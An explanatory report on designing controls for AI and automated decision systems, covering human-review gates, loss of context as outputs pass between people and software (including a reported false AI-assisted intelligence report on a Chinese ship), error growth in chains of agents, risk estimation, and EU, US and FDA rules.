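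An action gate enforces human review in software. One program makes the recommendation, and a separate program carries out the action only after a person has reviewed that case. The review record should name the reviewer, list the evidence she opened and identify the version of the data she saw. If the data change before the action takes place, the approval lapses and she has to review the case again. The gate should also reject batch approvals, so that an insurer's doctor cannot sign 50 medical denials at once.

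No gate can verify that a reviewer is thinking. She can open a required file without reading it, or wait out a minimum review time. It is better to require her to enter a fact that is in the source evidence but not in the recommendation, such as the wages an employer paid in a particular week. The software can sometimes check her entry against the record. She could still copy the number without considering it, but she would have to find the document first.

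The gate also needs a safe default for unreviewed cases, and the right default depends on how much harm a delay would cause. An unemployment agency can keep paying benefits, and an army can hold its fire. A hospital can't delay every sepsis treatment until someone finishes a form. The sepsis alert should reach a nurse immediately, and the gate should apply to actions such as cancelling an examination because the score is low. For card fraud, the bank could hold a payment for an hour and then release it unless an analyst confirms the block.

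Emergencies will sometimes justify waiving human review. A waiver should have a fixed end date and the same safeguards as an exception for an expired record. If a bank account is frozen by mistake, the bank can review the case afterwards and unfreeze it, but a later review can't undo a mistaken air strike, so an army should not allow waivers for decisions to kill.

### Information, time and authority to stop

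In Michigan, evidence independent of the program would be the employer's weekly payroll and the claimant's own explanation. For an insurer, it is the patient's record, and for an army, the original intelligence and fresh observation of the target. A summary written by the same system is not independent evidence, because it can repeat or leave out whatever caused the error. Reviewers need direct access to these sources, because people who must file a request for each document will soon stop asking.

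Protected time means managers schedule reviewers by the hour and give them no other duties during those hours. Scorecards like Cigna's undermine it by measuring how fast people clear cases. Managers need to know if a reviewer is unusually slow, but they should check the difficulty of her cases and the quality of her reviews before telling her to speed up. When the number of cases rises, managers should use the throughput limit to hold back the excess instead of reducing the time for each case.

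Reviewers also need authority to stop more than the case in front of them. An employee in Michigan who noticed the averaging error in three claims might have rejected those three findings while the program made the same mistake in thousands of others. She should have been able to suspend every finding that relied on averaged wages until someone outside the fraud team had examined the method. Some suspensions will be unnecessary, but investigating this one would have been quick because 93% of the automated findings were wrong, so a random sample of 20 would have contained about 19 errors.

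## When outputs are passed to other people and other software

A reviewer with enough time and authority can still judge only what reaches her. Other people and programs may have shortened an output, reworded it or turned it into a yes or no before she sees it, without anyone being careless. A provider can foresee, for example, that a customer will store its score in a database field that holds only one word.

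### One score through three hand-offs

In the bank fraud example, the model raises 1,089 alerts in one day, of which 90 are real frauds. Of these alerts, 989 score up to 94 and include 40 frauds, so about 4% of them are correct. The other 100 score 95 or more and include 50 frauds. A customer's hotel payment scores 82, just above the alert threshold of 80.

| Hand-off | What the receiver gets | What the receiver no longer has |
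|---|---|---|
| Model to alert queue | "Alert: yes" | The score, and the 4% chance of fraud that goes with it |
| Alert queue to customer file, through a note that a language model drafts | "Customer flagged for suspected card fraud" | The facts that a model raised the flag, that it concerned one payment and that nobody had checked it |
| Customer file to account software | A code that freezes the account | A person who could ask what "suspected" meant |

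The next morning an analyst phones the customer and releases the payment. Her decision goes into the alert queue, but the account software never reads the queue, so the account stays frozen.

The loss at the first hand-off is the easiest to calculate. Suppose freezing an account is justified only when the chance of fraud is above 30%. If the account software receives the scores, it can freeze the 100 highest-scoring accounts, and half of those freezes will be right. If it receives only "yes", neither it nor any later program can recover the scores, so every alert has the same 8% chance of being correct. The software must then either freeze all 1,089 accounts, including 999 that belong to honest customers, or freeze none and miss the 50 frauds it could have picked out.

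Passing on the score would help only if the receiver knew what it meant. A loan officer might read 82 as an 82% chance of fraud, about twenty times the true figure. Verbal estimates of probability can also lose precision when people pass them on. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysts, defines "likely" as a 55% to 80% chance. If the next writer drops that word, the reader will take the claim as a fact.

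People can also lose track of where a claim came from. If the bank reports the alert to a shared fraud register and another department later finds it there, the department may think it has a second source. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting.

### The false report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported the incident on 18 September, citing anonymous sources, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Later press accounts retell CNN's story, so they do not independently confirm it.

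According to Ynetnews's summary, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

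The second use of AI may have misled people more than the first. Someone reading a chatbot's answer knows where it came from. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) argues that the next reader instead receives a document from an analyst in the usual form, and calls this laundering authority. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, also thinks the familiar format made the analysis look conventional. That is plausible, but nobody has published the report, so we don't know whether it mentioned the chatbot or expressed any doubt.

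Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials only then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026) points out that too little is public to judge whether boarding the ship would have led to fighting.

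The ship's name and the exact date are not public, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, so the type of chatbot may matter less than it seems.

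Two other gaps matter more for designing controls. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on which checks the report went through before it reached the boarding force. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that CNN's account does not explain exactly how officials discovered the error. They may have caught it through a routine procedure, which could be relied on next time, or only because one officer happened to have doubts.

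The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. Later coverage contains no Pentagon reply. Three senior Democratic senators have asked that the inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, be given unrestricted access to investigate both this incident and the Minab strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

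The chatbot is only partly to blame. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to tell colleagues how uncertain their sources were. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from. Veteran officials told CNN that the technology also increases the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute intelligence quickly.

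### SCHUFA and who makes the decision

In the ship case, everyone involved worked for the same government. When a score passes from one company to another, each can claim that the other made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, on 7 December 2023.

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the result to lenders. After a lender refused a woman's loan application, she asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached her score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It maintained that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

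Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit agency's calculation of a score was itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

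The Court's main reason was that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from the agency, and the lender usually could not explain a score it had not calculated. Under the judgment, the agency needs one of the GDPR's three grounds for automated decisions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the ground is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

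Under the judgment, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how its buyer uses it. If one lender refuses anyone with a low score and another weighs the score with the applicant's income and savings, the same score may be a decision in the first case but not in the second. The Court did not specify how much reliance counts as "drawing strongly" on a score. An agency therefore has to find out how its customers use its scores, for example by asking each lender how often it grants loans to people who score below its usual cut-off.

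A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), concerned a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

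Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right against the lender, as the system's deployer. A person can ask the lender to explain the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision that seriously affects them. The decision need not be fully automated, so a lender cannot avoid this duty by having a clerk confirm each refusal.

None of these rights prevents a mistaken refusal, because the applicant learns of the score only after it has been used, and only if she suspects there was one.

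### Chains of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools and carry out several steps towards a goal. In a chain of agents, one agent's output becomes part of the next one's input. One agent might extract figures from invoices, a second summarise them and a third draft the payments. If the first misreads €1,900 as €7,900 because a scan is blurred, the summary will contain the wrong figure and no sign that the scan was unclear.

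If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and no later step corrects an error, the whole chain is right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A checker that catches and corrects half the errors at each step raises this to about 78%. These figures assume that any uncorrected error makes the final result wrong, and that the checker reads the original invoice rather than relying on the summary.

The way agents are arranged affects how much errors grow. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 configurations. It reports that errors grew 17.2-fold, relative to a single agent, when agents worked independently and nobody checked their results before combining them. With a central coordinator, errors grew 4.4-fold. The larger figure cannot mean that teams failed 17.2 times as many tasks, because single agents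 failed far more than 6% of tasks on these tests, and 17.2 times that rate would exceed 100%. The comparison between the two designs is more useful than either number.

In the same experiments, whether a team helped depended on the task. Central coordination improved results by about 81% on a financial task whose parts the agents could work on separately. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. An organisation should therefore be most cautious about chains in which each agent builds on the previous agent's work.

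Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made some agents error-prone in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that could also consult each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other structures they tested. The result supports giving agents a way to question what they receive, although the researchers inserted the errors themselves, as in the trial of traffic-light ratings.

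Errors can also build up when a model works repeatedly on its own output. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville had 19 models make long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields. By the end, even the strongest models had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. Newer models may do better. A deployer can run the same kind of test on its own documents by asking a model to make a change and then undo it, and comparing the result with the original.

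### Labels that survive copying

The simplest control is to label the content as AI-generated. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, with some exceptions, such as for tools that only help with standard editing. One of the two main methods is to attach a cryptographically signed record of origin to the file, using the C2PA standard developed by a group of technology and media companies. The record shows whether anyone has altered the file since, but it is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email.

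A watermark is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID, for example, slightly changes which words a language model chooses, in a pattern that a detector can recognise. The pattern survives copying, but it is harder to detect in short texts and after a person or another model rewrites the passage.

Even an accurate AI label on the whole ship report would have had limited value, because the analyst used AI both to identify the cargo and to format the document, and the label would not separate the two. The US military is promoting AI for routine work such as formatting. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* quotes the Pentagon's description of its GenAI.mil platform, which includes the ability to "format documents", though it is not known whether the analyst used that platform. If most reports carry an AI label because software arranged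 the headings, readers will learn to ignore it. The label needs to be on the individual claim, so that the sentence about the cargo is marked as a chatbot's unverified conclusion.

### Machine-readable limits and receiving software

A label of origin is only one of the things a receiver needs. The bank could send a short record with each alert, which other programs can read as well as people:

| Field | Entry for the hotel payment |
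|---|---|
| Claim | This payment resembles past card fraud |
| Source | Fraud model, version 4, with no human check yet |
| Date | Scored on 3 May at 02:10, valid for 24 hours |
| Uncertainty | About 4% of payments in this score range are fraudulent |
| Permitted use | Asking an analyst to examine the payment |
| Prohibited use | Freezing the account or assessing credit |
| Identifier | A number that every copy keeps |

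When the analyst releases the payment, the bank's software can use the identifier to find every copy of the alert and withdraw it. The alert should give the date of the underlying records as well as the date of the score, because a new score can be based on old data.

The uncertainty field is the hardest to fill in honestly. The bank can calculate its 4% from thousands of confirmed outcomes, but a chatbot that identifies a ship's cargo has no comparable record, and any percentage it gives is just more generated text. In that case the field should read "not measured", and no program should act on the claim automatically. People will also fill in fields badly. The analyst could have given "signals intelligence" as the source of the cargo claim, which would have been partly true but more misleading than leaving the field blank.

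Records like this have little effect unless the receiving software enforces them. The account software should reject an alert that lacks any of the fields, has expired or does not permit a freeze. When it sends the claim to another program, it should pass the record on unchanged. If the bank later wants to allow freezes, it has to authorise that as a new purpose rather than edit the field.

Such a check stops incomplete records but not false ones, and it doesn't cover alerts that people read aloud or retype. The bank can count rejections by sender, since a department whose outputs fail every day probably has a faulty data feed.

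Shared fields also require the organisations involved to agree on them. Officials told CNN that different parts of the US military and intelligence community use different tools under inconsistent safety standards, with no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information. Somebody would have to write and maintain such rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the division that helps teach Pentagon staff the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

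### A fresh check before an irreversible action

In the ship case, the control that worked was going back to the underlying intelligence before anyone boarded, though it worked late and possibly by luck. An organisation can make this check compulsory by listing the actions that cannot be undone and requiring someone outside the chain to trace the decisive claim back to its original evidence before anyone takes them. For the ship, that person would have read the manifest and the intercepts and asked a specialist what the listed material was. Rereading the report or asking another chatbot to assess it would not have met the requirement.

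The check should come before the preparations themselves become dangerous. Armed aircraft near a foreign ship can provoke a response even if nobody boards it, and a commander who has already launched them may be reluctant to call them back. A first check before launch would cover the original claim, and a shorter one before boarding would cover anything that had changed since.

A fresh check cannot correct evidence that is wrong. If the manifest had been forged, the officer who opened it would have confirmed the error. A fresh check is also impossible when the reviewer cannot get the original in time, for example because another agency holds it and will not release it soon enough. The safe default for unreviewed cases should then apply. People earlier in the chain may also check less carefully once they know someone else will check at the end, so the final reviewer should send each error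 back to the person who introduced it.

Checks like this are too slow for most hand-offs, and a bank can't trace every alert to its source. The bank should base the limit on the harm a mistake can do before anyone corrects it. An analyst can unfreeze an account in a minute, but the customer whose hotel payment scored 82 may have missed her rent by then.

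## Choosing controls in proportion to the risk

Most strong controls disrupt work too much to use everywhere. Expiry dates delay decisions, input checks reject good cases and throughput limits create queues. An organisation that applied every control to every output would probably drive its staff to a tool with no controls. Organisations therefore need a way to decide which misuses are material, meaning serious enough, even with existing controls in place, to require another control or cast doubt on whether the system should be used.

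### Estimating harmful actions

ISO 14971, the medical device standard, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Draft guidance on applying the standard to machine learning (ISO, 2025) contrasts this with general AI standards, which define risk as the effect of uncertainties on objectives. The general definition suits managing a business. But if a bank wrongly freezes an account and the customer misses her rent as a result, she has suffered harm under ISO 14971's definition, even though the bank's objectives are hardly affected.

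A rough count of harmful actions covers the probability half of the device definition:

harmful actions a year = outputs × share wrong × share of wrong outputs followed × share not caught before harm

Suppose a benefits office receives 20,000 recommendations a year to suspend someone's payments (all the office's figures are invented). If 5% are wrong, that makes 1,000 wrong recommendations. Staff follow 75% of them, or 750. Colleagues or claimants notice a fifth of those in time, so 80% lead to a missed payment:

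20,000 × 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 600

The office won't know these shares exactly. If the share that is wrong could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and each of the other two from 60% to 90%, the estimate ranges from 216 to 1,296 missed payments. If 216 would be enough for the office to act, it can act now. If it would act only above 500, it should first measure whichever share it knows least about.

The formula also leaves out cases where the system should have raised an alert but did not. A hospital would need a second estimate for those, starting from the number of missed patients.

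### Deciding which misuses are material

The office can repeat this calculation for each misuse it foresees. The first row below is the example above, and the other rows describe other uses of the same tool.

| Misuse | Calculation | Harmful actions a year | Effect on each person | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff suspend payments without opening the file | 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.8 | 600 | Two weeks without income | Yes |
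| Staff use the tool on self-employed claimants, for whom nobody has tested it | 400 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.8 | 60 | Two weeks without income | Yes |
| A manager uses the list to send reminder letters | 5,000 × 0.05 × 1 × 1 | 250 | An unnecessary letter | No |
| A housing office receives the flag and starts evictions | 200 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.2 | Loss of a home | Yes |

The letters cause more than four times as many errors as the recommendations about self-employed claimants, but each error in a letter does little harm. Among self-employed claimants, 15% of recommendations end in a wrongly missed payment, compared with 3% in the main group. The office should calculate the rate for each group as well as the total, because totals alone would make the self-employed row look minor beside the 600 in the first row.

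The organisation also needs to estimate how many errors its existing procedure causes. If staff working without the tool wrongly suspended 900 people each year, 600 with the tool is an improvement, although it may still justify another control. The US government similarly asks its own agencies, in rules discussed below, to assess the effects of using AI and of not using it.

### A separate limit for irreversible harm

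The eviction row comes to one wrongful eviction every five years. If the office multiplied each figure by a cost in money and added up the results, the missed payments could far outweigh the evictions in the total. The office can repay a missed payment with interest, but it may be unable to give a family back its home. The problem is worse for an army, which cannot offset a strike on a school against hours saved elsewhere.

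Irreversible harm therefore needs its own limit, which savings elsewhere cannot buy off. Suppose the office accepts no more than a 1% chance a year of causing any wrongful eviction. If *p* is the chance that a single flag leads to one, and the housing office receives 200 flags a year:

1 − (1 − *p*)^200 ≤ 0.01

This gives a maximum *p* of about 1 in 20,000. At present *p* is 0.2/200, or 1 in 1,000, which makes the yearly chance of a wrongful eviction about 18%. By the rule of three, the office would need 60,000 flags without a wrongful eviction to show that it had met the limit, which would take 300 years at 200 flags a year.

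No test can supply that evidence, so the office has to choose a control that works even when the model is wrong. It could stop sending the flag to the housing office, or require a fresh check of the original evidence before anyone starts an eviction. The same reasoning led the Defense Science Board to recommend safe corridors for friendly aircraft.

Setting the limit on acceptable risk at zero would be a mistake in many fields. A hospital that refused every tool that might contribute to a death would reject some that prevent more deaths than they cause. Whoever sets the limit should compare it with the risk under the existing procedure, and should not be someone whose budget the system protects.

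### Comparing controls one at a time

The office is considering three controls for the main misuse. Its software could refuse unsuitable inputs, such as a wage record with no dates, which would cut the share of wrong recommendations to 3%. Better review could cut the share of wrong recommendations that staff follow to 40%. An independent check before each suspension could leave 30% of the remaining errors uncaught.

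| Change | Calculation | Harmful actions left | Extra staff hours | Hours per harmful action prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.8 | 600 | 0 | |
| Refuse unsuitable inputs | 20,000 × 0.03 × 0.75 × 0.8 | 360 | 500 | 2.1 |
| Improve the review | 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 320 | 1,667 | 6.0 |
| Add an independent check | 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.3 | 225 | 3,292 | 8.8 |

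The hours are based on the assumptions that staff spend 20 minutes correcting each of 1,500 refused inputs and then run them again, that better review adds five minutes to every recommendation, and that the independent check takes ten minutes for each of the 19,750 suspensions staff approve. The independent check prevents the most harm, but refusing inputs prevents the most harm per hour of work, so an office with one spare employee should start with the inputs.

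Better review may also lead staff to reject more correct recommendations, which the table does not account for. If they reject another 2% of the 19,000 correct recommendations, 380 people will keep receiving money they are not entitled to, which is more than the 280 wrongful suspensions that better review prevents. The office may still decide that better review is worthwhile, since losing income usually harms a claimant more than an overpayment harms the state, but it should make that judgement openly.

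### Why the gains may not multiply

It is tempting to adopt all three controls and multiply the improved shares:

20,000 × 0.03 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 72

The formula is valid only if each share is a share of the cases that reach that stage. The 40% has to be the share of the remaining wrong recommendations that staff follow, and the 30% has to be the share of those followed recommendations that the check misses. If an office measured the two shares separately, using errors a careful person could find in the file, it cannot assume that they apply to every error.

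Suppose 200 of the 600 remaining wrong recommendations come from a false entry in an employer's payroll record, and the model, the reviewer and the independent checker all rely on that entry. Staff will follow all 200, and the check will miss them all. The measured rates still apply to the other 400, which leaves 400 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 48. The total is 248, more than three times the 72 the office expected. The reviews before the Minab strike seem to have failed in this way.

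Controls can also weaken each other even when they share no source. Refusing bad inputs may remove the errors that reviewers found easiest to spot and leave them with harder ones. The office should measure the result again after adding each control, and look first for evidence that is not shared by the model and the reviewer.

### Safe design before warnings

ISO 14971 sets an order of preference for controls. The manufacturer should first try to make the design inherently safe, then add protective measures to the device or the manufacturing process for the risks that remain, and only then provide information for safety and, where appropriate, training.

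At the benefits office, an inherently safe design would give the recommendation software no way to suspend a payment. A protective measure would hold each suspension until an employee has entered the weekly wages from the employer's record. Information and training would include a warning in the manual that the tool can wrongly treat average wages as actual ones.

The order makes sense because each step down relies more on the people whose behaviour it is meant to control. Leaving out a connection works even when staff are busy, and a gate works unless someone finds a way around it, but a warning works only if a hurried employee reads it, remembers it and acts on it. The experiments on COMPAS warnings and on physicians with AI training suggest how weak this last step can be, though the West Point cadets did pay attention to whether a system had been extensively tested. Staff also need information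 at every level, because they have to know why the software has refused a case.

A protective measure can itself cause harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes one such case. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the US Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. A tactical director later ordered launchers back to ready status, meaning only to prepare. The change triggered an automatic engagement, and the battery shot down a second friendly aircraft. The director either did not know this would happen or did not remember it in time. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether a control creates new hazards. Testing that sequence on a simulator might have exposed this one.

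### A control for each pattern

The table applies this order to the six patterns of misuse. Where the best control is a change in how people work, the software can still enforce part of it.

| Pattern | Strongest control | Weaker control in common use | Cost of the stronger control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use outside tested conditions | Software refuses cases outside the statement of use | Limits listed in the manual | Disuse: some people who would benefit get no output, and staff may turn to an untested tool |
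| Outdated model or unsuitable data | Software withholds the output until someone checks the expired record against an independent source, and the deployer suspends a model that fails its retest | A date on the screen | Delay, and valid cases that drop out while they wait |
| Transfer to a new purpose | The system rejects requests for any purpose without its own test and approval | A contract or policy that forbids other uses | Delay: useful new purposes wait for evidence |
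| Recommendations followed as commands | Reviewers record their own judgement first, and managers set no targets for agreement | General warnings and AI training | Delay, and more correct recommendations rejected |
| Human review skipped or only nominal | An action gate, with a limit on how many cases enter the queue | A rule that a person must approve each case | Backlogs, and harm from late action in emergencies |
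| Outputs passed on without context | The receiving software rejects incomplete or expired claims, and someone makes a fresh check before irreversible actions | A label that says "AI-generated" | False alarms over missing fields, and delay |

The ranking is based mainly on how each control works, because few experiments have compared two of them on the same task. The case for a stronger control grows with the number of people affected, the severity of the harm and the difficulty of reversing it. A bank that holds a card payment for an hour needs only a date on the screen and a phone number for complaints, because the customer can undo a mistaken hold with one call.

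### The EU AI Act's four main duties

The AI Act divides the work of controlling risk between the provider and the deployer for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide on public benefits.

| Article | Who must act | Duty that bears on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider | Estimate the risks of the intended purpose and of foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
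| 13, information | Provider | State in the instructions the system's accuracy, its limits and the foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may lead to harm |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
| 26, deployer's duties | Deployer | Follow the instructions, give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it, check the input data it controls, monitor the system, and suspend use if it presents a risk |

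Article 9 uses much the same order as ISO 14971: design first, then controls for risks that design cannot eliminate, then information and training. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so an insurer's target for agreement with a forecast is more a matter for the deployer under Article 26. Neither article specifies how long a review should take or how many reviewers a deployer needs.

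For remote biometric identification, which includes many face-recognition searches, Article 14 also requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Detroit's rule requires independent evidence, which a second person comparing the same two faces does not provide.

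None of these duties applied in December 2026. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until the duties apply, a loan applicant in Europe has to rely on the GDPR's existing rules on automated decisions, which the Court applied to SCHUFA.

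### M-25-21 and the "principal basis" test

American federal agencies already have duties to match controls to risk. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21), issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in 2025, classes AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This classification can apply whether or not a person oversees the decision, so adding a reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the category.

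M-25-21 presumes that many uses of AI are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and detecting benefit fraud. For these systems, an agency must test before deployment, assess the effects, monitor performance, train operators, provide human oversight and offer a timely human review or appeal where appropriate. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must stop using a system that does not comply. Agencies had until 3 April 2026, 365 days after OMB issued the memorandum, to document all this.

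Agencies do not always have to meet these requirements. Limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, though the officer must recertify the waiver every year and the agency must normally publish a summary. The requirements also do not apply if an official documents that an AI output in a listed category is not a principal basis for the decision.

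That last exception is the easiest to abuse, because an agency can argue that its staff make the decision and merely consult the score. A high rate of agreement between staff and the system would cast doubt on this argument but not disprove it, since staff should often agree with an accurate system. The agency could get better evidence by giving two groups of staff the same cases and showing the recommendation to only one group. If the groups' decisions differ greatly, the recommendation has a strong influence, and the agency would find it hard to maintain that the output is not a principal basis for the decision.

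M-25-21's scope also has gaps. It does not count software as AI if people wrote all the rules that define its behaviour, so a federal version of Michigan's unemployment system might not qualify, despite the harm that system did. It also calls for agencies to match their precautions to the risk from a system's *intended* use, even though it lists inappropriate repurposing as a source of risk. The Federation of American Scientists warns of fragmented governance and uneven protection for the people AI systems affect. Because each agency makes its own determinations, one department could treat a kind of score as high-impact while another treats it as ordinary software.

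### The FDA's test for clinical software

In medicine, American law asks whether a doctor can check a recommendation for herself. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, explains when such software escapes regulation as a medical device. It must meet four criteria:

- It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
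- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, and not to a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test. If the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would remain under FDA's oversight. The imaginary hospital's sepsis alert, which calls for an examination within 30 minutes, would almost certainly also fail the criterion.

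Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still did not define "time critical", which leaves developers uncertain about software for decisions that take hours or days. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by another law firm, Arnall Golden Gregory, says that FDA links the limit to automation bias, which can be especially strong when time is short.

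The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends and makes possible, so a program can meet it even if the hospital gives doctors no time to use the explanation. A deployer should therefore not treat the absence of device regulation as evidence that its staff review the program's advice. Lack of time is only part of the problem, because people in Shaw and Nave's experiment followed wrong advice about as often without a time limit as with one.

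The agency also relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation. Software that gives a specific directive normally fails the third criterion, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that recommends one antibiotic for a doctor to consider. Under this policy, developers don't have to add bad alternatives to the screen. But a doctor who sees only one option may find it harder to notice that another was appropriate, so the hospital should test the program on cases where its recommendation is wrong.

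The guidance is not binding, but its advice on labelling is useful to any provider. FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, the required inputs and their quality, and the validation results, and that the output identify missing or unexpected data. A separate January 2025 draft on AI in regulated devices goes further. *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions* (Henry and Forton, 2026) explains that manufacturers should include overreliance and underreliance in their risk analysis. Manufacturers may also need to make users check the output when the model's confidence is low, and in some cases compare people using the AI with people using a similar device without it.

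### The gap in military rules

Neither the AI Act nor M-25-21 covers targeting software. M-25-21 excludes national security systems and points to other policies for them, including the Pentagon's 2023 Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".

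Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think these systems have escaped scrutiny because people assume that commanders still use their own judgement when software only advises them. They respond that the software narrows the options before a commander sees them, and that she may be unable to verify its recommendations under time pressure.

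The directive's glossary does list cueing and prioritising potential targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon system may do. But Maven's recommendations can go to many weapons, so it is hard to treat Maven as part of any one of them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways seem right on the main point.

The Pentagon answers that people select the targets and that the law already binds those people, as Hegseth told the Senate. On that view, a tool that only advises needs no weapons directive. This would be persuasive if the people reviewing targets did not rely on the software or its data, but in the Minab case they apparently relied on the data.

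The department's AI strategy of January 2026 puts more weight on speed. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Hegseth's call to adopt AI at "wartime speed" and thinks the Pentagon has judged that moving slowly is worse than moving before it has settled questions of safety and oversight. Delay can lead to soldiers' deaths, and a sound estimate would include that risk. It would also need the rate of wrong targets, which the published figures for Maven leave out.

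Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to name one accountable person for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets, and to require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage. They also propose mandatory legal reviews of the software, and logs that auditors can read, which would help investigators. To catch errors like the one at Minab, a revised directive should also require reviewers to consult a source with a separate origin.

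Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system engages a target with lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exception for urgent defence. The group bases the figure partly on research into how quickly drivers of automated cars become aware of a situation, and calls it a minimum rather than a guarantee. The rule would achieve very little for decision support, since the 20-second checks that an Israeli officer described for Lavender were already four times as long as the minimum. The group's other proposal, to make suppliers document known failure modes and appropriate uses before the Pentagon awards a contract, would be more useful here.

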